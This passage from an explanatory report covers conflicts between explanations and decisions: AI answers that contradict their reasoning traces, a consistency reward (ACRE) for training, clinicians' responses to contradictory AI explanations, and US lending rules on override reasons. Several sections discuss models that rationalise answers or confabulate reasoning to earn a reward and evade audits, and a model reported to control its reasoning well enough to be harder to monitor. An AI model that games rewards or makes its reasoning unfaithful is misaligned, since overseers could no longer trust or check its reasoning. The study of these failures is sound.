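| With ACRE | 87.5% | 90% | 82.8% | 86% |

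Consistency fell after GRPO in every column. It also fell in the human check, from 86% to 82%, but this is weak evidence because the difference is only two answers out of 50. On MMVU, 17.7% of answers were already inconsistent before GRPO, and GRPO, which rewarded only the answer, raised that to 20.3%. Most of the inconsistency in this model must therefore have another source.

These overrides mostly did harm. Huang and colleagues found that 18.4% of MMVU responses from a related model, Video-R1-7B, combined correct reasoning with a wrong answer, while 2.5% combined wrong reasoning with a correct answer. The model's accuracy on MMVU was 62.9%, so about half of its wrong answers came after correct reasoning. If every answer had followed its trace, accuracy would have been around 79%. The opaque correction in the hospital example could draw on blood tests that the baseline lacked, but there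 seems to be no comparable reason for Video-R1-7B's departures from its trace.

### A reward for consistency

After the model has written a trace and chosen an option, ACRE's training program shuffles the options, shows the model the same question and trace, and asks for an answer again. It then adds a reward that depends on both answers. The table shows the reward values that worked best, and the total if a correct first answer also earns 1 point. It leaves out smaller rewards for format and length.

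| First answer | Answer after shuffling | Added reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 0 | 0 |

The third row addresses the most common failure in Video-R1-7B, a sound trace followed by the wrong letter. Ordinary GRPO gives such a response no reward for correctness, while ACRE gives it 0.9 if the model picks the right option on the second try. The fourth row gives a small reward for consistently wrong answers, which seems to help even though it looks odd. When Huang and colleagues removed that reward, accuracy on MMVU fell from 65.6% to 64.3%, and when they raised it to 0.5, accuracy fell to 62.9%.

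Compared with GRPO, ACRE raised average accuracy by 2.2 points on three video benchmarks and by 1.5 points on two maths benchmarks. It took 24% more computing time in one comparison. Most of the video gain came from MMVU, where accuracy rose from 60.8% to 65.6%. On VideoMME, it rose by only 0.3 points. Huang and colleagues report results for different reward values on MMVU itself, so the best setting probably overstates the gain there. But even the worst setting they list beat GRPO, with 62.9% accuracy. When they trained only on videos and tested on maths, ACRE also raised accuracy by 1.5 points on MathVista and 1.2 on MathVerse.

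### Whether the reward improves the reasoning

A model could earn a consistency reward by reasoning better, by basing its answer more closely on the trace, or by writing traces that fit answers it had already chosen. Huang and colleagues' results mainly support the second explanation. They used the shuffling procedure as a test as well as a reward, counting how often the model gave the same answer after shuffling. On MMVU, the model did so 31.4% of the time after training on worked examples, 49.8% after GRPO and 74.6% after ACRE. Consistency between trace and answer, as measured by the judge, was only half a point higher after ACRE than after worked examples alone.

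GRPO therefore raised one measure of consistency and lowered the other, probably because many traces in the worked examples end with a line such as "thus the answer is (C)". When the options change places, a model that copies the letter C picks a different option and fails the shuffling test, even though it has followed the last line of its trace, as the smaller models did in Garcia's experiment. Failing this test shows that the answer depends on the letter, which isn't the same as contradicting the reasoning.

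Passing the test doesn't prove that the model used its reasoning. The model sees the video again on the second try, so it could ignore the trace, answer from the video both times and get the full reward. It could also pass with a trace that rationalises an early guess, as long as the guess is clear in the trace. Planting errors in the traces of the ACRE and GRPO models and comparing how often their answers changed would help to show which model depends more on its trace.

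SAIL-RL instead has a judge grade the text. The judge accepts a wrong answer if it matches faulty reasoning, so rewarding consistency alone would reward bad reasoning. SAIL-RL therefore also grades whether the reasoning is coherent and grounded in facts. A text judge can examine the reasoning steps, which ACRE's shuffling of the answer options can't do. But a model can satisfy the judge by writing something that merely reads well, whereas ACRE requires the model to give the right answer again after the options are shuffled.

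Either kind of reward could turn non-entailment into confabulation, which is harder for an audit to detect. Instead of deriving 24 and answering 48, a model rewarded for consistency might change a step so that the derivation gives 48. Debot and Marra's penalty on image classifiers carried a similar risk. ACRE's gains in accuracy suggest that it did more than make traces match their answers, since changing a trace to fit a wrong answer wouldn't correct the answer. However, the gains don't show that the reasoning steps improved.

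The risk may grow as models gain more control over what they write. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, is among the best models it has tested at controlling the contents of their own reasoning. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### Finding the cause of a contradiction

A transcript can show that an answer contradicts its trace, but it is a poor guide to why. In the triangle response, 24 visibly became 48. The explanations in the trace are accidental typing and a demon, with no mention of the wrong label or a memorised answer. Anthropic could identify the likely cause because it had the training data and access to the model's activations.

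Several quite different causes could produce the same contradiction, and telling them apart takes evidence from outside the transcript.

| Possible cause | What would help to confirm it |
|---|---|
| A chance slip when the model wrote the answer | Rerun only the answer step many times from the same trace |
| A misread list of options | Shuffle the options and see whether the answer follows their content |
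| A memorised answer | Change the numbers in the problem, or check the training labels |
| A summary that left out the model's last change of mind | Read the full trace |

An outside auditor can test any model that accepts questions by changing the numbers in a problem. Rerunning the answer step requires a model that will continue from a supplied trace, which is easiest when the weights are public. Developers of closed models keep the training labels and often the full traces private, so an outsider can often report a contradiction without being able to explain it.

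## What clinicians do when the explanation and the recommendation disagree

Few studies test this conflict directly. A direct test would show doctors an alert beside an accurate, readable score that counts against it, then compare their decisions with those of doctors who saw only the alert. The closest experiment kept an AI's recommended dose but scrambled the reasons for it. The next closest are trials in which the AI was sometimes wrong and its explanation either didn't fit the advice or revealed the fault. Experiments that compare advice with and without an explanation are less relevant, and interviews show only what clinicians say they would do.

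### An insulin dose with scrambled reasons

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. It can list the ten factors that most raised or lowered the dose, such as recent blood glucose readings. Eight clinicians tried it on 40 cases. Four had one to three years of experience, and the other four had at least four. They chose doses in three rounds at least a week apart, first without help, then with the system's dose, and then with both the dose and its explanation. Each time they rated their confidence from 1 to 10. The study measured accuracy as the average difference between the clinicians' doses and doses set by three specialists.

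| Help given | Average error (units of insulin) | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The drop in error from 1.01 to 0.89 was not statistically significant. The clinicians also saw the same cases in every round, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

In another test with 10 cases, He and colleagues kept the AI's dose but shuffled its explanation without telling the clinicians. They randomly reassigned the contributions among the factors, and experts checked that none of the results would make sense even for an unusual patient. On a measure that combines dose accuracy and confidence, the benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, and junior doctors were the most likely to do worse.

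This is weak evidence because it comes from only eight doctors and ten cases. The combined score also makes it hard to interpret. A doctor who noticed that the reasons were absurd and kept the same dose, but felt less sure of it, could lose points for sensible doubt.

Shuffled reasons also differ from reasons that support the opposite recommendation. Suppose high glucose adds 2 units to a patient's dose and poor kidney function subtracts 1, so the explanation supports an increase of 1 unit. If the researchers swap the two numbers, so that high glucose subtracts 1 and poor kidney function adds 2, the total is the same, but a diabetes doctor can see that both reasons are wrong. In an override, each reason would be medically sound, but together they might support a decrease while the system recommended an increase. A doctor who didn't add up the list could miss this, because no single item would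 look odd.

### When a language model's diagnosis or explanation was wrong

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group had no help. The other three each saw GPT-4's advice in a different format: a brief answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

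The table shows how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. For the list of five, it counts only the first diagnosis.

| GPT-4's advice | Brief answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right, explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
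| Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

The third row is the most like an override, because a sound explanation accompanies a diagnosis that doesn't follow from it. Radiologists followed these wrong diagnoses somewhat less often than those with a wrong explanation, so some may have noticed the mismatch. But GPT-4 made only five wrong diagnoses in the brief format and seven at the top of its lists, and the rows cover different patients. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the correctness of the explanation made little difference.

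The step-by-step format produced no cases of this kind. In all four of its wrong diagnoses, the reasoning was wrong too. The trial therefore can't show what radiologists do when a model's reasoning supports one diagnosis and its final answer is another.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. They scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without help, 7.2 points higher than those who saw a brief answer and 9.7 points higher than those who saw a list. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's errors. The table supports this when the reasoning group is compared with the list group, but not with the brief-answer group, because the reasoning and brief-answer groups both followed about 30% of the wrong diagnoses or fewer.

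Some of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning may come from better advice. GPT-4's diagnosis was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% when it gave a brief answer and 65% when it gave a list and only the first item counted. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage, but they note that this also removes the cases where the format could matter most. The advantage remained in a separate analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the advice.

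### Heatmaps that gave a biased model away

An explanation can also conflict with a recommendation by showing that the recommendation has a bad basis. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier and larger experiment, in which 457 hospital clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused patients' acute respiratory failure. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of a chest X-ray that most influenced the model.

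The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Such a heatmap gives a clinician reason to ignore the prediction, the kind of reason Pollock calls an undercutting defeater.

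Most clinicians don't seem to have used it that way. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points alone and by 9.1 points with heatmaps. The difference was about 2 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the heatmaps may have helped a little or not at all.

The heatmap passes the basis test from the hospital example, because it shows what the prediction was based on. But clinicians had to work out that a coloured patch over the bones meant the model was estimating age. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A written warning that the prediction depended on bone density might have been easier to act on, though the experiment didn't test one.

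### Whether explanations affect decisions at all

A contradictory explanation can change a doctor's decision only if the doctor pays attention to it. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Depending on the case, the doctors saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the most important factors.

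The AI's recommended doses alone shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour compared with no advice, and doses with an explanation shifted them by 85 ml. For the other drug, the shift was the same with and without the explanation. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful were no more likely to follow the explained advice, so Nagendran and colleagues warn against judging explanations by what clinicians say about them. Several doctors said the listed factors didn't seem physiologically plausible. The study measured influence, not accuracy, because nobody knows the best doses for these patients.

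*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a similar result for diagnosis. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant. Only eight of the studies in the review, or 15.7%, were rated at low risk of bias.

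Some of the same researchers then observed 38 doctors in a simulated intensive care ward for *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). The doctors examined a mannequin, read its charts and chose doses before they saw any advice. The researchers had invented the AI's recommendations, and two of the six that each doctor saw were dangerously high or low. The screen also showed four kinds of explanation, including the most important factors and similar patients from the training data.

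The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe ones rises to 92% if it includes cases where the doctor asked for a senior opinion. Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of the doctors, recorded 37% more glances at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones. But the doctors didn't look more at the explanations, the monitor or the patient's chart. They seem to have compared the AI's dose with the one they already had in mind.

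This worked well because the unsafe doses were extreme and the doctors had just examined the patient. It might work badly for the patient with a NEWS2 score of 3 and an abnormal kidney test. A nurse who has taken the vital signs is likely to think the patient is at low risk, as the score indicates. If she judges the alert against her own opinion, she may dismiss it even though it is based on a blood test she hasn't seen.

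### What clinicians say

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who work in intensive care in Australia. They showed the clinicians a tool that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient's early warning score will set off an alarm. For one patient, two methods of explaining the same alert each listed three factors. The main factor from one method matched the vital sign that triggered the alarm, but none of the factors from the other did.

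The participants weren't very concerned about such differences as long as the alert was accurate. One nurse said she would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was poor, because it was up to staff to find out what was wrong. A senior doctor was used to different pieces of evidence leading to the same conclusion, but said that information out of context could make him less certain.

Every alert in these interviews was correct. On a ward, staff have to decide before they know whether an alert is correct, and a strange explanation may be their only warning of a false alarm. The two explanations also conflicted with each other, but neither contradicted the alert. Rahman and colleagues suggest that future studies test predictions that conflict with a clinician's own reasoning.

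Other experts have accepted a prediction while rejecting its reasons. *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians* describes a test in which specialists reviewed five correct classifications from a model for Alzheimer's disease. In 14% of their answers, they said the classification was right but the reasons were wrong.

Clinicians may not look at an explanation if they already agree with the prediction. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed 16 HIV care staff a mock-up of a tool that predicts whether treatment will stop controlling the virus. They report that participants wanted more explanation when the tool disagreed with them. This finding rests mainly on one participant, who would click to see why the AI had rated a patient as high risk if they thought the risk was moderate or low, but probably wouldn't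 if they agreed with the rating.

A doctor with this habit would miss some overrides. If she already thinks a patient is at high risk and the alert matches her view, she won't open the explanation and learn that the readable score counted against the alert. It is uncertain whether clinicians behave this way. The intensive care doctors disagreed with most of the unsafe doses but didn't look at the explanations any more than usual, even though these were already on the screen.

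Some of the HIV staff wanted explanations for another reason, which was to decide how to help a patient. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from a lack of transport, they would work on that first. If the explanation came from the part of the system that was overruled, it could lead staff to work on the wrong problem.

Explanations can also make a clear prediction confusing. In *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols* (Anjara, Janik and colleagues, 2023), ten oncologists thought aloud as they looked at a tool that predicts whether lung cancer will return. The tool gave a risk, such as 61%, and showed two or three past patients who had influenced it. Seven of the ten said that these examples confused or misled them. One asked whether the tool had compared the patient with just those two people or with a larger group, although the model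 had learned from more than a thousand patients.

The same oncologist objected to an example in the second, more complex case because the past patient had received a different type of treatment and surgery, and thought the two patients should have had very different predictions. Here the explanation made the score less believable to the oncologist. But we can't tell from the interviews whether that doubt was justified, because the oncologists' judgments weren't compared with the patients' outcomes.

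### Medical language models that depart from their reasoning

Doctors who use language models could face this conflict if a model reasons toward one diagnosis and gives another. *CLExEval* (Ajmal, Roy and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in two small models, the general-purpose GPT-4o-mini and the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1. It used five versions of each of 40 rare cases, ranging from the full case to one without its most important clues. Each model wrote out its thinking and then a final response.

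GPT-4o-mini gave the wrong diagnosis in 86 of the 200 versions. In 59 of those 86 (68.6%), or about 30% of all 200, the correct diagnosis appeared somewhere in its reasoning. HuatuoGPT-o1 gave the wrong diagnosis in 100 versions, and the correct one appeared in its reasoning in 44 of them, or 22% of all 200.

The true rate of overrides is probably much lower. Ajmal and colleagues used a program to check whether each trace had considered the correct diagnosis. A trace that lists two diseases, rejects the correct one and settles on the other would count as having considered it, even if the final answer follows from the trace. The full version of each case also contained the name of the diagnosis, so a model could have copied it into its reasoning. Both of GPT-4o-mini's failures on that version were counted as mismatches.

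Having another language model check the answers may not solve the problem. Ajmal and colleagues gave four models 142 answers that human experts had judged clinically wrong, along with the correct diagnoses. The strictest model passed 47.9% of the answers, and HuatuoGPT-o1 passed every answer for which it returned a valid score. The models graded the quality of the answers, not their consistency with the reasoning, but a hospital that wanted to scan reasoning traces automatically would need experts to check the scanning tool's accuracy.

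Some apparent mismatches are only unfinished answers. *MamaReason* (2026) describes clinical models that reach a diagnosis in their reasoning but don't return an answer the testing program can accept. When prompted to continue, they gave that diagnosis in 67 of 75 cases in one comparison and 58 of 75 in another. Some of the remaining answers may have contradicted the reasoning.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a larger study, found a close match between diagnosis and reasoning. It scored ten models on real hospital cases, once for the diagnosis and once for the reasoning given to support it. Across 3,033 answers, the two scores never differed by three points or more. This doesn't rule out superficial pattern-matching, although the paper concludes that it does. The researchers had asked the models to justify their diagnoses, and a model could write a good justification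 for a diagnosis it had reached in some other way. Asking for a justification may also explain why the match was closer than in CLExEval, where the models reasoned before they answered. The cases differed too, since CLExEval used rare diseases and removed clues.

Experiments that alter the reasoning suggest that AI models' medical answers often don't depend on individual steps. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested commercial models on 100 medical exam questions by removing one reasoning step at a time and asking for the answer again. According to the summary in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), only about 10% of removals changed the answer, and removing a step improved answers about as often as it harmed them. Like the basis test, this method can miss a step that matters when another step supports the same answer.

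*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that models' correct clinical answers often depended less on the stated reasoning than their incorrect ones did. This may be because models recall the answers to familiar questions, as Boppana and colleagues found with general knowledge. A doctor who checks only whether a model's diagnoses are right would then learn little about whether to trust its explanations.

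### Warning systems in use

None of these studies describes a warning system in everyday use that records when a readable score and an opaque model disagree. The Australian tool comes close, because its model predicts a readable score. But its alert can differ from the current score without contradicting it, since a patient can have a low score now and a high one in eight hours.

Copenhagen's emergency call centre has a system that listens for signs of cardiac arrest and alerts dispatchers without explaining why. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) reports that dispatchers recognise about 75% of cardiac arrests, and that in a study of past calls the system alone found more of them, and faster. But a randomised trial found no significant difference between dispatchers who received its alerts and those who didn't, because dispatchers rarely acted on the alerts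 adequately. Amann and colleagues suggest that dispatchers may have lacked trust in the system, which raised many false alarms and didn't show what in the call had triggered an alert.

In Copenhagen, the alert conflicted with the dispatcher's own judgment, so the trial can't show whether a readable score would have helped or done harm. To find out, a hospital or call centre would have to record the score, the model's estimate and the final alert for the same patient at the same moment, along with what staff did and what happened to the patient.

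## What lending rules and records show

When a US lender turns down an applicant, federal law requires it to give reasons and specifies which part of its decision process those reasons must come from. Hospitals, by contrast, can choose what to display beside an alert.

In 1976, Congress added the duty to give reasons to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the Senate's argument that lenders who know they must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate, and that applicants who learn why they were turned down can work out where their credit is weak. The statement of reasons is called an *adverse action notice*. Regulation B sets out what it must contain. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the regulation and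 interprets it in numbered official comments.

### Which part the reasons come from

Comment 7 on paragraph 9(b)(2), in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, deals with overrides. It covers lenders that combine a scorecard with human judgment. Its main rule is that the reasons the lender gives must come from the component the applicant failed.

Suppose an applicant gets 85 points on a scorecard with four factors and applies to three lenders that use the scorecard in different ways. The first lender refuses anyone who scores below 100. This applicant is refused because of the score, so the reasons the lender gives must come from the scorecard's factors. Comment 5 describes two acceptable methods for choosing among them. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the cut-off, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

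| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the cut-off | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of employment | 12 | 24 | −12 | 27 | −15 |
| Housing | 15 | 20 | −5 | 31 | −16 |
| Existing debts | 22 | 30 | −8 | 34 | −12 |
| Past payments | 36 | 28 | +8 | 38 | −2 |
| Total | 85 | 102 | −17 | 130 | −45 |

If the notice gives two reasons, the first method selects length of employment and existing debts, while the second selects housing and length of employment. Both notices would comply, although they explain the same refusal differently. The regulation doesn't set a number of reasons, but the CFPB advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

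The second lender passes anyone with at least 80 points and then has a loan officer read the file. The officer sees that the applicant's income is seasonal and refuses the loan. Because the applicant passed the scoring stage, the reasons given for the refusal must come from what the officer reviewed. Giving "length of employment" as a reason would be wrong, even though it is a weak point on the scorecard, unless the officer also considered it.

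The third lender treats 75 to 95 points as a grey band, where a loan officer decides instead of the score. Here too, the officer refuses because of the seasonal income. The reasons must then come from both components, for example length of employment and seasonal income.

Only the second lender's decision is an override. The first lender's scorecard supported the refusal, and the third lender's supported no conclusion.

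Other comments limit the reasons any of these lenders can give. Comment 2 requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. Under comment 4, a lender that uses a scoring system can't leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant won't see what it has to do with credit. The CFPB's example is the age of a car. If a feature such as a past bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, comment 8 requires the lender to name that feature.

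Comment 3 is more lenient. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice can list "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. Most people could guess that, but someone whose notice lists "number of credit accounts" may not know whether to open another account or close one.

These rules therefore impose something close to the basis test, one of the three tests for explaining an override. They don't require the second lender to disclose that the applicant passed the score, and comment 3 exempts it from much of what the prediction test would require.

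A refusal letter may also contain a second list that is easy to mistake for the reasons. Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score in refusing someone to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. An applicant with a good credit score can still fail the lender's own assessment. The letter then lists what kept the score from being higher, much as the hospital's screen listed the NEWS2 factors beside an alert that a kidney test had triggered. Under Comment 9, this list doesn't satisfy the duty to give specific reasons.

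### When an opaque model overrules a scorecard

Comment 7 covers a scorecard combined with human judgment. It doesn't mention a second model overriding a scorecard, so readers have to infer the rule for that case from the other comments.

In the loan example based on Kanziga and colleagues' hybrid system, the scorecard estimated a 35% chance of default and the opaque correction added 22.5 points. The lender refused anyone above 50%. One could treat the scorecard and the correction as two components and say that the applicant passed the first and failed the second. By analogy with comment 7, the lender would then have to take its reasons for the refusal from the correction.

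Alternatively, one could treat the whole calculation as a single scoring system, since both parts are statistical. Comment 4 would then apply to the sum. The lender could name a scorecard factor if it was a principal reason for the total of 57.5%, but it couldn't leave out the inputs behind the correction, because without the correction it would have approved the loan. The two readings differ on whether the notice may include scorecard factors, but under either one, a notice that lists only scorecard factors is inadequate.

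This is stricter than the standard suggested for the hospital, which could just admit that it had no readable reason for the alert. Under Regulation B, a lender can't explain a refusal by saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, and "our second model rated you as high risk" seems to be the same explanation. A lender that can't identify the inputs behind a correction probably can't use that correction to refuse people.

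The CFPB's circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) concluded that lenders may not use complex algorithms if doing so leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own methods is no defence. Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons for refusal. The circular also cited a rule that lenders can't just tick the nearest reason if the real one isn't listed. For example, a lender whose model reacted to a falling bank balance before each payday couldn't tick "insufficient income" just because it was the closest match on the form.

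Some lenders use a separate method after the decision to estimate how much each input contributed. The circular noted that such methods only approximate the model. It required lenders to be able to validate the approximation and warned that this might be impossible for less interpretable models.

Comment 5 offers limited help here because both its methods depend on each factor having its own points. Suppose an opaque model adds 22.5 points when an applicant has both a new job and a recent move, but nothing for either alone. Neither factor has its own score to compare with an average. Removing either would reverse the refusal, so a careful lender would name both, but a method that scored each factor separately might identify neither.

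### What examiners found

The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) describes examinations of car lenders that scored applicants with machine-learning models, some of which had more than a thousand input variables. Examiners found that the lenders hadn't done enough to ensure that their refusal notices complied with the law, including in how they chose the reasons to give when a refusal was based on a model's score. The lenders also hadn't validated that their method of choosing reasons gave accurate results.

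The examiners told the lenders to test and validate their methods. The lenders changed their policies and sent in validation reports, which the examiners were still reviewing when the CFPB published its findings.

These findings concern missing checks, so they don't show whether the notices were right. The number of lenders is unknown, because the CFPB refers to "institutions" in the plural even when a finding applies to only one. The CFPB doesn't mention any system in which a scorecard and an opaque model disagreed.

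Still, the lack of validation matters more for these models than for a scorecard. A notice that gives four reasons leaves out six of a scorecard's ten factors, but 996 of a model's thousand variables, so the model's applicant depends almost entirely on the method that picks the four.

### The rules in force in December 2026

The comments on reasons remain in force, but US agencies have withdrawn or replaced much of the guidance around them.

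| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B's comments on reasons | Which factors a notice must name | In force |
| CFPB Circular 2022-03 | Reasons for decisions by complex algorithms | Withdrawn May 12, 2025 |
| CFPB Circular 2023-03 | Proper use of the sample forms | Withdrawn May 12, 2025 |
| Credit-scoring guidance, 1997 | Types, limits and tracking of overrides | Rescinded April 17, 2026 |
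| Model-risk guidance, 2011 | Managing models, including analysis of overrides | Replaced April 17, 2026 |
| Revised model-risk guidance, 2026 | General principles for managing models | Current, but not enforceable |

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars. They were among 67 documents the agency withdrew on the same day, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), which also explains how consumers' lawyers can still use them in court. The withdrawal had a limited effect because the 2022 circular based its main argument on the regulation and the comments. But it removed the explicit statement that lenders must be able to validate after-the-fact explanation methods, so a lender could now argue about how much checking the word "accurately" in comment 2 requires.

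Two rules changed Regulation B in 2026. KPMG gives their effective dates as June 30 and July 21. The first narrows the collection of data on small-business lending. According to the NCLC, the second makes three major changes: it removes liability for neutral practices that have a discriminatory effect, weakens the ban on discouraging people from applying, and largely stops for-profit lenders from offering special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of these changes alters the rules on giving applicants reasons for adverse decisions.

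Civil rights and community groups have challenged the second rule in court. Their October 29 suit targets the same three changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*), so its outcome shouldn't affect what a notice must contain.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners on November 4. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) uses "super intelligence" to mean what most people call artificial intelligence. The framework covers credit decisions but sets no supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The advocacy group Better Markets objects that the framework ignores the fair-lending risks of algorithms that deny credit without clear reasons, as reported in NJTODAY.NEWS's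 *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Banks must still follow Regulation B regardless of the framework, so the objection matters mainly because the framework could affect whether examiners keep looking for the failures that the CFPB found among car lenders.

### How supervisors expected banks to track overrides

A bank that rejects an applicant whose score passes (a high-side override) has to send an adverse action notice, but it owes no reasons to an applicant it approves despite a failing score (a low-side override). A bank that wants to know how its overrides turn out therefore has to keep separate records.

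The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) gave the most detailed instructions. It divided overrides by their basis:

- **Policy overrides** follow special rules that management has set for certain kinds of application.
- **Informational overrides** use facts that the scorecard lacks, such as large deposits at the bank.
- **Intuitive overrides** rest on a "gut feeling".

Meehl's professor with the broken leg would be an informational override. The distinction is useful because the same override rate can have different causes. A bank with many informational overrides that cite large deposits should probably add deposits to its scorecard, while one with many intuitive overrides may need to review how its loan officers make decisions.

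The OCC expected banks to count each type of override, measure how the resulting loans performed, and set a maximum override rate. It also expected them to monitor the override rate for signs that the scorecard was missing something important. It expected large lenders to report on their models at least quarterly. Examiners had already seen banks use scorecards inconsistently and override them too often.

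The 1997 guidance described a case where one model's score overrides another's. A bank might score applicants both on credit risk and on how likely they are to carry a large balance from month to month, which earns the bank interest. It would then reject some people with high credit scores because they pay in full every month, and accept some with low credit scores because they carry a balance. The OCC warned that combining two sound models like this could distort a bank's analysis of its results, and told banks to track the two scores jointly. If a bank rejected someone for paying in full, its notice would presumably have to give reasons from the second score.

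In 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued broader guidance on model risk, often known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The agencies asked banks to analyse their overrides, and treated a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, as a sign that the model needed revision.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded both documents on April 17, and the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly issued a replacement. The passages on validation and monitoring in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommend comparing a model's output with what later happened. They don't mention overrides, but a bank could extend the comparison to them. The new guidance isn't binding, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law.

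The replacement also excludes generative AI and AI agents. It covers a gradient-boosted correction to a scorecard, but not a language model that reads the application file and overrides the scorecard. The agencies plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of generative AI and AI agents. Regulation B doesn't distinguish between these systems and the ones the replacement covers, so lenders must give applicants refused by either the same kind of reasons.

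### How overridden loans perform

Low-side overrides produce loans, so a lender can see how many borrowers repay. Suppose loan officers approve 100 applicants who failed the score, and 8 default where the scorecard predicted 12. The gap of 4 percentage points suggests that the officers chose well, but it could easily be chance, because the standard error of the default rate is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 100), or about 3.2 points. With 1,000 such loans, the standard error would be about 1 point, and the same gap would be convincing evidence that they did.

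The lender also has to wait to learn whether borrowers are creditworthy. The OCC noted in 1997 that this may not become apparent until 18 to 24 months after they get their loans.

High-side overrides, in which a lender rejects applicants whom the scorecard would have approved, are harder to judge because rejected applicants leave no repayment record with the lender. If an opaque model turns down 1,000 such people, the lender can't tell how many would have repaid. It could find out by approving a small random sample of them and accepting some extra defaults. Without such a test, the lender can learn from its records whether its overrides in favour of applicants were wise, but not whether the overrides that led to rejections and notices were.

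The best-known field evidence comes from *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), a randomised experiment with lenders who made credit decisions with help from an outside company's machine-generated credit model. A randomly chosen group also received a slider to adjust the model's assessment using their own judgment. These lenders had better credit outcomes than those without the slider.

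Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a bank's own override reports, where the officers who override most may also handle the most unusual applications. The experiment supports the view that people can know something useful that a model doesn't. However, it tested the effect of giving lenders discretion, not the effect of each override. Moving a slider a little may leave the decision unchanged, and some of the larger adjustments may have been mistakes that better ones outweighed. People were also correcting a model, which is the reverse of the hybrid systems above, so the result doesn't show that an opaque model improves decisions when it overrules a readable scorecard.

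### What European law requires instead

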